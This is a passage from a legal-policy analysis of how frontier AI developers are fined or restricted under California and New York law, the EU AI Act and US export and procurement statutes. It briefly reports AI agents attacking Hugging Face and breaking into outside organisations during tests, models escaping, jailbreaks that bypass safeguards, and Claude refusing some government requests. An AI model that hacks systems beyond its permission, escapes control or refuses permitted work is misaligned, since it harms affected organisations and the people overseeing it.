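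The laws address this in several ways. They punish a company for failing to report an incident, but having one is not in itself a violation. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, as does New York, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). SB 53 also excuses a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. It protects employees responsible for handling critical safety risks if they go to the authorities, which makes it harder to keep an incident secret. If these protections raised the chance of discovery in the example from 20% to more than 30%, reporting would be cheaper than silence. New York's higher fine for later violations could have the same effect, since silence would have an expected cost of $800,000 if the missing report counted as a second violation.

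None of this guarantees leniency to a company that comes forward. Aviation has a better model. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA. An AI law could promise a much lower fine for a self-reported violation, unless the developer acted deliberately or somebody was hurt.

The OpenAI case could lead developers to disclose either more or less. In his complaint, Bonta uses the company's own admission of more than 80 incidents against it, which may make other developers' lawyers wary of disclosure. But he also criticizes OpenAI for withholding details, so disclosing less did not prevent the lawsuit.

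Confidentiality also weakens the argument from reputation, because customers cannot punish Larkspur for what is in an incident report they never see. California will publish only anonymous totals, starting in January 2027. Confidentiality is reasonable for incidents, because the state needs prompt and candid information more than customers do. It makes less sense for proven violations, which should be public.

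Besides encouraging vague promises, the fines give a developer a reason to weaken promises it has already made. Larkspur could avoid a fine for skipping its 60 days of testing by first cutting the period to ten days. It could then release Egret before publishing the new framework, because SB 53 gives a developer 30 days after making a material change to publish it with a justification. The law lists ten topics that every framework must cover, including outside testing, but it doesn't set a minimum amount of testing. Setting one would be a better remedy here than a larger fine.

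### Do fines fall hardest on smaller developers?

A flat maximum fine is a much larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so a $1 million fine equals nearly 18 hours of its revenue, compared with 11 minutes for a company the size of Anthropic.

The present laws largely exempt smaller companies from fines. In California, a frontier developer below the $500 million threshold must still report critical incidents, publish basic information about new models and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but SB 53's fines don't apply to it. New York's penalty section also covers only large developers. A court can informally consider the size of a company above the threshold, since the fine depends on severity and $1 million is only the maximum.

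If anything, the exemption is too generous. A young company with little revenue could train a model as dangerous as Egret, and California could not fine it under SB 53 for concealing an incident. The state would have to rely on another law, as it does for part of its case against OpenAI.

RAISE Act 2.0 would narrow this gap because, according to PYMNTS, it would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years. The objection is strongest here. Suppose a start-up has spent that much but earns only $100 million a year, or about $274,000 a day. A fine of $1 million a day would be more than three times its daily revenue and could bankrupt it within months, while the same fine would barely affect a company with Anthropic's revenue. A start-up that can spend $1 billion on models can afford to write an incident report, so the law should cover it. But the daily maximum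 should depend on the company's resources, perhaps on the larger of its revenue and its spending on models, so that a start-up without sales isn't exempt and a very large company doesn't pay only a few minutes' income.

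## Fines and market restrictions under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act links a developer's maximum fine to its turnover. It also lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, take a model off the market, which regulators cannot do under the three state laws. The Commission acts through a department called the AI Office. The Act is still not a licensing law, because a developer can release a model without waiting for approval.

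The strictest duties fall on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning risk large enough to affect the whole EU. A provider is any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual US threshold. Providers must test these models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Suppose Heron is such a provider, and $1 million of the $3 million it earns each day comes from European customers.

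These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Enforcement starts a year later for models that were on sale before the duties began, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

### From questions to an evaluation

A case normally starts with a request for information. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires each request to state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for false or incomplete answers.

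Larkspur could object that a question isn't necessary to check its compliance. It could also refuse to admit an infringement, a right the Court of Justice recognised in the competition case *Orkem* (1989). If it needs more time, it has to ask before the deadline and give reasons.

It is less clear whether Larkspur could challenge the request in court, because EU courts review only acts with binding legal effects. In competition cases, a company may ignore a "simple" request and must answer only if the Commission issues a formal decision. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes a similar distinction for some AI systems under the Act. However, the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model for failing to comply with any Article 91 request, so Larkspur would be unwise to ignore one.

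The AI Office can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may appoint outside experts, and a panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by sending an alert.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for Heron's source code and weights, and for as much access as Larkspur's own employees have. The Commission can also make Larkspur switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. Larkspur may object that an expert lacks independence, for example because he recently worked for a competitor. Since the Commission must demand access by a formal decision, Larkspur could also challenge the demand in court, most plausibly by arguing that it goes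 further than the evaluation requires.

### Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model

The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission ask a provider, "where necessary and appropriate", to comply with certain duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Only the request to reduce a risk expressly depends on an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern", so the Commission could argue that it may ask for a withdrawal without evaluating the model. Larkspur would reply that a withdrawal can't be necessary when nobody has tested Heron.

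Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If Larkspur offers in those talks to block Heron's access to hacking tools, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter. Both sides have reason to prefer this, because the Commission gets an enforceable safeguard without a long dispute and Larkspur can keep selling Heron.

Otherwise Larkspur has a right to a hearing. *Article 94*, the Act's provision on procedural rights (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), applies Article 18 of a 2019 EU regulation on product safety checks. Article 18 normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts.

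If Larkspur refuses to withdraw Heron, the Act's only stated sanction is a fine. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment", a charge that grows until a company complies, but it authorises only fines. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, expressly allows such charges.

### Fines of up to 3% of turnover

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a fine can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has to find that the provider, intentionally or negligently, did one of four things:

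- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- ignored a request for information or answered it falsely or incompletely;
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- refused access for an evaluation.

Larkspur's turnover is about $1.1 billion, so its maximum fine is about $33 million, 33 times California's maximum. A company with $47 billion in turnover, Anthropic's annual rate in May 2026, would face up to $1.4 billion. The €15 million figure sets the maximum for companies with turnover below €500 million. Using the previous year's turnover helps fast-growing developers. If a company's revenue triples in a year, its maximum fine is 1% of its current revenue.

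A turnover-based fine can still be too small to deter a violation, because it isn't tied to the profit from that violation. Skipping the 60 days of testing on Egret would bring Larkspur $60 million in profit, so a $33 million fine wouldn't deter it even if the fine were certain. Refusing to withdraw Heron could also be profitable. If a third of its European sales are profit, that profit would exceed the largest possible fine after 99 days. The Commission could make another request and impose another fine, but it would have to repeat the procedure.

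That procedure gives the provider considerable protection. The Commission must first send its preliminary findings, and Larkspur has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages. It can deny the violation, or argue that it wasn't negligent or that the proposed fine is disproportionate. Three weeks is short for a dispute about years of test logs, although Larkspur can ask for an extension.

Larkspur also receives the documents cited in the findings, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the Commission's full, unredacted file, but they may not share it with Larkspur's staff. This arrangement would be a useful model for American cases that depend on confidential test results. The Commission has five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts the period, up to a total of ten years plus any time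 spent in court.

### What signing the code of practice changes

Much of the Act's wording is broad, so a company can't easily tell how much testing is enough. The EU therefore published a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025, drafted by independent experts, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories, and explains that signing is a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance and does not exempt a company from the law. Meta refused to sign in July 2025.

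The code's safety chapter requires each developer to write its own detailed safety framework defining the risks it will accept, to follow that framework and to give it to the AI Office. The chapter also sets some fixed requirements of its own, such as reporting a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

Signatories can use the code to show that they meet their duties, while other companies have to justify their own methods. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office expects providers to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

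Breaking the code, however, is not one of the four grounds for a fine. If Larkspur skipped outside tests it had promised under the code, the Commission would still have to show that its remaining tests fell short of the Act. California's law makes enforcement easier because it punishes a large developer directly for breaking its own framework. But California's law lacks a minimum like the code's, which a developer can't lower by rewriting its framework.

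### Does the Act contain an emergency order?

Before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, the European Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. This power is in Article 5(3) of the Commission's procedural rules, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* notes. It is the nearest thing to an emergency procedure for general-purpose models, as the AI Act itself has no separate one.

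Such a decision would bind Larkspur immediately, without a judge's approval. The rule sets no maximum duration and requires no prior hearing, although Larkspur could argue that Article 94 entitles it to one as soon as possible afterwards. Larkspur would not yet have access to the Commission's file, because access begins only with the preliminary findings.

The Commission needs a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning evidence that at first sight shows a breach of the Act. This requirement could be an obstacle if Heron proved dangerous even though Larkspur had broken no rule. The Commission would probably argue that a provider of such a model has failed in its duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. That argument is plausible, but it comes close to treating every unexpected danger as a violation.

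Larkspur could also challenge the rule itself. The Act required the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards", and a power to ban a model before a hearing seems to go beyond that. In the Digital Services Act, legislators granted interim powers expressly and required each order to last for a specified period. The Commission's best precedent is *Camera Care* (1980), in which the Court of Justice found an implied power to order interim measures in a competition regulation that didn't mention them. The outcome is uncertain, and a legislature could avoid the dispute by putting the emergency power in the statute.

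If the Commission received the outside tester's report on Heron, it could respond on roughly these timetables:

| Route | Likely time before the Commission acts |
|---|---|
| Interim measure, or an urgent Article 93 request with the hearing afterwards | Days |
| Article 93 withdrawal after an ordinary hearing | A little over two weeks |
| Article 93 risk reduction after a full evaluation | Probably months |

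These are estimates based on the rules, since the Commission has not publicly used any of the routes. Its record in competition law suggests that "days" is optimistic. In 2019 it ordered the chipmaker Broadcom to stop using certain contract terms while an investigation continued. The order came less than four months after the Commission sent Broadcom its objections, and it was the first such order in 18 years.

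### Going to court in Luxembourg

A provider can seek to overturn a decision by bringing an action for annulment in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, generally within two months. As with a US challenge to an agency order, filing doesn't suspend the decision. To have it suspended, Larkspur would have to ask the court's president for interim relief and show that it has a serious case, that it will otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and that the balance of interests favours it.

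The harm requirement would be difficult for Larkspur to meet. EU judges usually treat lost money as reparable unless the loss threatens the company's survival, and Larkspur would keep two-thirds of its sales. In theory, it could later claim damages from the EU, but only if the Commission had committed a sufficiently serious breach of the law.

The president can act quickly. In July 2001 the Commission ordered IMS Health, which sold data on medicine sales in Germany, to license its data structure to competitors. The president provisionally suspended the order in August, within days of the company's application, and extended the suspension in October. The Commission eventually withdrew the order.

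Microsoft waited much longer for the court to rule. In March 2004 the Commission fined it €497 million and told it to share technical information with competitors and offer a version of Windows without a media player. Microsoft asked for interim relief in June. The court's president refused it in December, but the Commission had agreed not to enforce the disputed measures while he decided. The court upheld most of the Commission's decision in September 2007, more than three years after Microsoft sued.

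A company can also ask for a faster trial. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, sued in November 2023 over a decision that brought it under the EU's law on dominant digital platforms. It failed to get interim relief in February 2024 and lost the case in July, eight months after suing. A wrongful eight-month withdrawal of Heron would cost Larkspur about $240 million in European sales, and one as long as Microsoft's case would cost about $1.2 billion.

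The balance of interests can decide whether a company gets temporary relief, as it did for Amazon. In September 2023 the General Court's president temporarily excused Amazon from publishing a database of its advertisements under the Digital Services Act. Six months later the vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed that order, finding that the public interest in the law outweighed Amazon's interests. The public interest in keeping a dangerous model off the market would usually be stronger than in publishing an advertising database.

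Judges have more power over fines than over market restrictions. They can annul an unlawful order to withdraw a model from the market but can't replace it with their own, and they usually defer to the Commission on complex technical questions. Article 101 gives the Court of Justice of the European Union, which includes the General Court, "unlimited jurisdiction" to cancel, reduce or increase a fine. In September 2022 the General Court used the same kind of power to cut Google's fine over Android from €4.34 billion to €4.125 billion, four years after the Commission imposed it.

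### What the Commission has done since August 2026

By early December, the Commission had asked questions and issued warnings, but no fine, evaluation or market restriction against a general-purpose model had become public. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, or 29 August, according to Mondaq. One set went to leading developers and covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

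On 11 September a European Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The spokesman was answering questions about OpenAI's agents, which had attacked Hugging Face in July. Anthropic had also disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests.

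Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already voluntarily supplied documents that the AI Office considered insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). On 6 November the Commission sent them further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission had learned of some from the press. She described opening investigations as a possible later step, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), so "investigating"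 in the October headlines probably didn't mean formal proceedings.

If a case follows, the companies have a serious defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. That is sensible policy, but the exemption offers little support for it, because it depends on whether the model has reached the market rather than where it does damage. The Commission would have a better case if the escaping model were already on sale. Even if it won the argument, withdrawing or recalling a model that a company uses only internally would achieve little, because customers don't have it.

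A fine under the AI Act is unlikely to come soon. The Commission opened a Digital Services Act case against Meta in April 2024 but did not issue preliminary findings about scam advertisements until 3 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*. It has opened more than a dozen cases under that law since 2023 and fined three companies. The Commission says its decisions must be well proven to survive in court, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. If it opened an AI Act case against a developer in January 2027 and moved as slowly as it did against Meta, it would issue preliminary findings in August 2029.

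## Two restrictions the US government placed on Anthropic in 2026 under older laws

The US government restricted Anthropic twice in 2026 under older laws. Unlike the European Commission, it has no law written for taking a frontier model off the market. In March the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, used procurement law to shut the company out of military work. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from two new models, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone.

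The June restriction is the closest thing the United States has had to an emergency order against a frontier model. The March restriction grew out of a contract dispute. Anthropic challenged the March restriction in two courts but never sued over the June one.

### The export-control halt in June

Anthropic considered Mythos 5 too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. It sold the public Fable 5, which is essentially the same model with extra safeguards. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), Anthropic had let the government try the model before release and worked with officials on its risks. On 12 June, within days of Fable's release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access within 90 minutes.

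Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States as well as those abroad, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were American, so it switched off both models for all customers worldwide, including American companies that the order did not mention.

Export controls normally require a licence to send sensitive goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. They can also apply inside the country under the "deemed exports" rule, which treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California as exporting it to that person's home country.

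The government did not publish the order or name the law behind it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) infers that the law was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That act lets Commerce privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent these "is informed" letters to chip companies that sell to China. Such a letter can take effect at once, and the company's competitors may never see it. Just Security calls the breadth of the order unprecedented, because no export control had applied to the models before and no foreigner anywhere could now use them.

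Most of what is known about the reason for the order comes from Anthropic. The company said the order cited national security and that officials were worried about reported ways to "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards. It also said the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. If that is right, it is hard to see why Commerce singled out Anthropic, but if it is wrong, anyone with a Fable account may have had access to something close to Mythos.

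A developer with an ordinary right to sue would want to make two arguments against these letters, though neither would certainly win. The first is that hacking is not obviously a weapon of mass destruction, although Commerce has other grounds for the letters and could argue that hackers might attack, say, a chemical plant. The second is that a Fable user may not receive an export at all, because the model stays on Anthropic's computers and the user gets only its answers. Commerce advised in 2009 that supplying computing power over the internet was not in itself an export.

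Commerce reversed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic reopen Mythos 5 to a limited set of vetted users, and on 30 June it lifted the restriction on both models. In a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required". Access began to return on 1 July.

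FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* reports that the government and Anthropic had agreed on new guardrails in the meantime. HSF Kramer says Anthropic also changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' nationality, presumably so it could obey such an order without cutting off all users. Just Security had urged Commerce to publish the steps that would resolve the danger, which would have shown other developers how to avoid the same treatment.

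The restriction lasted 18 days. A similar one on Heron would cost Larkspur $54 million in sales.

### Why export law leaves little for a judge to review

A provision of the Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. 4821, exempts officials' actions under that law from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the notice rules in section 558, stays under section 705 and review under section 706. Larkspur would therefore lose most of the legal protections and remedies it had in its hypothetical lawsuit over Heron.

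A company can still claim that an order violated the Constitution. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court said it would not read a statute as barring such claims unless Congress had made that intention clear. A company can also claim that officials acted entirely outside their powers, but this almost never works. In 2025 the Supreme Court called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a long, desperate throw in American football. In the closest export case, *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company asked the courts to suspend its place on a trade blacklist. A federal appeals court refused, holding that the company had to show a violation of a clear and specific command in the statute, not just offer a better reading of the law.

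Commerce also hears appeals against its own decisions. The company has 45 days to appeal, but the order stays in force unless the official hearing the appeal suspends it.

Congress made this exemption because export policy is part of foreign policy, it sometimes has to change very quickly, and nobody has a right to sell missile parts abroad. These reasons apply well to a shipment of chips to China, but they are much weaker when the order predictably removes a product from the American market, because the companies and hospitals that lose it are not exporting anything.

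Anthropic chose to negotiate. HSF Kramer suggests that other businesses consider doing the same, since cooperation may bring faster results than a lawsuit. The dates support that advice. In the supply-chain dispute, Anthropic got its first court ruling 17 days after it sued. If it had sued on 12 June and a judge had moved as quickly, the ruling would have come on 29 June, only one day before Commerce lifted the order. But a company that cannot realistically sue has little to bargain with, so the speed of the settlement does not show that its terms were fair.

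One customer, a legal technology company called Legion with staff in Canada, sued the government over its loss of access. Once Commerce lifted the order, the government could argue that there was nothing left to decide. Courts make an exception for disputes that end too soon to be litigated and are likely to recur, but Legion would need to show a reasonable expectation that the government would cut it off again. An order that lasts two or three weeks can therefore escape review even without section 4821.

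### How the contract dispute became a security designation

The supply-chain dispute is much better documented in public. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the events, most of which neither side contests. The Defense Department had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, under a policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 it told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for either use.

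On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies that national security depends on its product.

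Anthropic refused. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including work unrelated to the military. On 4 March Anthropic received two formal letters, each relying on a different statute.

The first statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the Defense Department exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system.

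The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It is broader because it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains the procedure. The agency head must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond first. If the agency head finds an urgent national security interest, notice and response can come afterwards, "as soon as practicable".

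Hegseth made that urgency finding on 3 March. The Department then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). CGTN (2026) reported that the government had never before publicly given this label to an American company.

### The California case

Anthropic sued twice on 9 March because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, may hear challenges under section 4713, and they must be filed within 60 days of notice. Anthropic took the rest of its case to the federal trial court in San Francisco. In both courts it claimed that the government had punished it for its speech, denied it due process, exceeded its authority under the statute and acted arbitrarily.

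The San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, 27 days after the announcements. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for criticising it, and that the Fifth Amendment entitled Anthropic to a hearing before the government acted. She also found that the designation did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk.

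The government's weak record mattered a great deal. Its whole explanation was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic had secret access to Claude once the military had installed it, which the government later dropped. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The only remaining justification was that the Department no longer trusted Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

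The government's other dealings with Anthropic made the claimed danger harder to believe. Just after the designation, the Department was still negotiating and said "we are very close here". By August, officials were discussing how to use Mythos in sensitive work.

Lin also upheld a claim under section 558 of the Administrative Procedure Act, which forbids agencies from imposing sanctions that no law authorises. Other developers could use the same claim to challenge a penalty that has no basis in law, but not one Commerce imposes under the export statute, which exempts it from section 558.

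Her judgment cancelled the section 3252 designation, the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, and the orders that nine agencies had issued to carry out the President's announcement. According to the National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), she refused to suspend the judgment even briefly, because the government could not identify any harm from obeying her earlier injunction for more than five months. The Department can still choose to buy its AI from another company.

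### The Washington case

Anthropic did much worse in the D.C. Circuit. It asked for a stay on 11 March, and the court refused on 8 April, 35 days after the company received its letters. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict". The judges agreed to hear the case quickly, and held the argument on 19 May.

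On 25 September the court upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that "manipulate" does not require a bad motive. The majority reasoned that Anthropic changes how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the Department could reasonably worry that a system built on Claude would fail in combat. On free speech, the majority found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its opinions about AI regulation. It rejected the due process claim because the Department had notified the company promptly and then given it a fair chance to respond.

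Judge Karen Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports her view that Congress meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

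Henderson seems to have the better reading. "Manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious tampering, and courts often read the last word of such a list in light of the others. The majority's reading also covers almost every frontier developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. Larkspur might train its model to refuse a request to satisfy a published safety standard, and the Pentagon could then cite that refusal as a supply-chain risk.

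The two courts also weighed the same facts differently. In 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had promptly fixed the problem. The D.C. Circuit treated refusals of government requests as evidence that the Department's worry was reasonable. Lin found that Anthropic could enforce its military usage policy only as a contract, while Katsas wrote that the company was "willing and able" to enforce restrictions through training.

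The results conflict less than they appear to. The appeals court considered whether the Department could keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it. Only Lin considered the ban on contractors' private business with Anthropic, which is the hardest part to explain as a security measure.

### Where the dispute stood in December 2026

The section 3252 designation is void, but the one under section 4713 remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably with all its judges. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly important legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by late November.

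Two days after that filing, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The company had gone public the day before at a value of almost $2 trillion. It says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). Given Anthropic's size, the appeals court was probably right to call the financial risk contained, but a smaller developer that sold mainly to defence contractors could have gone out of business before the September ruling.

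### Notice, reasons, time limits and access to a judge

| | Export-control halt | Supply-chain designation |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 90 minutes to comply | Three-day ultimatum about the contract, but no formal chance to answer the security finding first |
| Reasons given | Order not published; jailbreaks, by Anthropic's account | Written findings and a four-page memorandum |
| Time limit | None made public; lifted after 18 days | None |
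| Access to a judge | Ordinary review excluded by statute | Trial court for one designation, only the D.C. Circuit for the other |
| First ruling | None in a case brought by Anthropic | 27 days after the announcements in California; 35 days after the letters in Washington |
| December 2026 | Lifted | One designation cancelled, one in force |

The 90 minutes would be easier to defend if the danger was real, because a longer warning might have let hackers copy what they needed before the models went offline. The claim of urgency is much weaker in the supply-chain case. The Department had argued with Anthropic about the contract for months and then gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the Department also used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. If the Department could allow six months for the removal, it could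 have spent ten days hearing Anthropic's side first. A pause on new contracts would have been enough to stop new purchases at once, which is the Department's best argument for urgency.

The hearing afterwards was also slow. The Department reaffirmed its decision on 3 June, 91 days after Anthropic received the letters. That is about the longest wait the Supreme Court considered in *Mallen*, where an independent grand jury had already found probable cause. In Anthropic's case, the official who made the first decision had also set the ultimatum, and nobody outside the Department had checked the decision. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says in its petition that the majority excused the missing notice as harmless because a response would not have changed the Secretary's mind. If courts accept that reasoning, officials who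 are unwilling to listen will have less need to hold a hearing.

Neither restriction had a known end date. Section 4713 requires the agency to review its exclusions every year but lets it renew them indefinitely. The 180 days for removing Claude ran out around the beginning of September, before the D.C. Circuit had decided whether the removal was lawful. Although the court expedited the case, it took more than six months, so a ruling for Anthropic would have come too late to prevent most of the disruption.

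The choice of statute affected Anthropic's chances in court as much as the facts did. In the same dispute with the same Secretary, the company won under a law that refers to "an adversary" and lost under one that refers to "any person". Under the export law, it would have struggled to get a court to hear the ordinary claims at all. An official who wants to restrict a developer can choose among these laws and has an obvious reason to choose the one with the weakest judicial review.

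### The case for speed, secrecy and deference

The government's strongest argument for speed is that a widely available model can do damage during litigation. If a jailbreak turns Fable into Mythos, thousands of people could use it within hours of learning the method. The government also issued the June order without waiting years for new legislation. A broadly worded older law may be the only tool available against a danger Congress did not foresee.

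Secrecy also has a practical justification. Describing the jailbreak in a public order would show more people how to do it, and an order based on intelligence might reveal how the government had obtained the information. These are reasons to withhold technical details and sources, but not to withhold which statute the government used, what the order prohibited or when it would end.

One argument for judicial deference is that judges lack the military's information and do not answer for a failed mission. After the D.C. Circuit's April ruling, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that "military authority and operational control" belong to the President and the Department, not to a technology company. At a July hearing in California, government lawyers added that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't inspect Claude as it would a piece of hardware, according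 to International Business Times' *Judge Rules Pentagon Illegally Punished AI Firm Anthropic*. The Department must therefore trust the supplier.

This is a good reason to let the Pentagon choose its own suppliers, as Lin's judgment does, but not to let officials punish a supplier elsewhere in the economy, where they have no special military expertise. The argument from opacity is also too broad, because it applies to every developer's models and would let the government exclude any of them by claiming to have lost trust. Lin accepted that national security decisions deserve deference, but she tested the claimed danger against what officials had said and done at the time, which a judge can do without making military decisions or evaluating a model.

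### The Center for American Progress's proposal

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026), Adam Conner argues from the sequence of events that the administration has built a licensing system without asking Congress for one. Commerce restricted Fable and Mythos ten days after the President's June order. Two weeks later OpenAI held back GPT-5.6, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given it the "green light" for a broad launch. Conner is certain that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to its competitor.

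For Fable and Mythos, the term "de facto licensing" is almost an understatement. Lutnick's letter of 30 June ended an actual licence requirement that had applied for 18 days, at least to foreign users. It is less certain that OpenAI was subject to de facto licensing, because it might have cooperated anyway for its own commercial or safety reasons. Developers had no published standard to meet in either case.

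Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects to the lack of safeguards against abuse. He suggests that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Both examples are hypothetical. The finding of retaliation in California makes the general worry more credible, but it does not show that the June order was also retaliation.

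He wants Congress to give the executive a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic has also accepted the basic idea. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company's view that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic has also drafted a bill under which a judge would issue the order.

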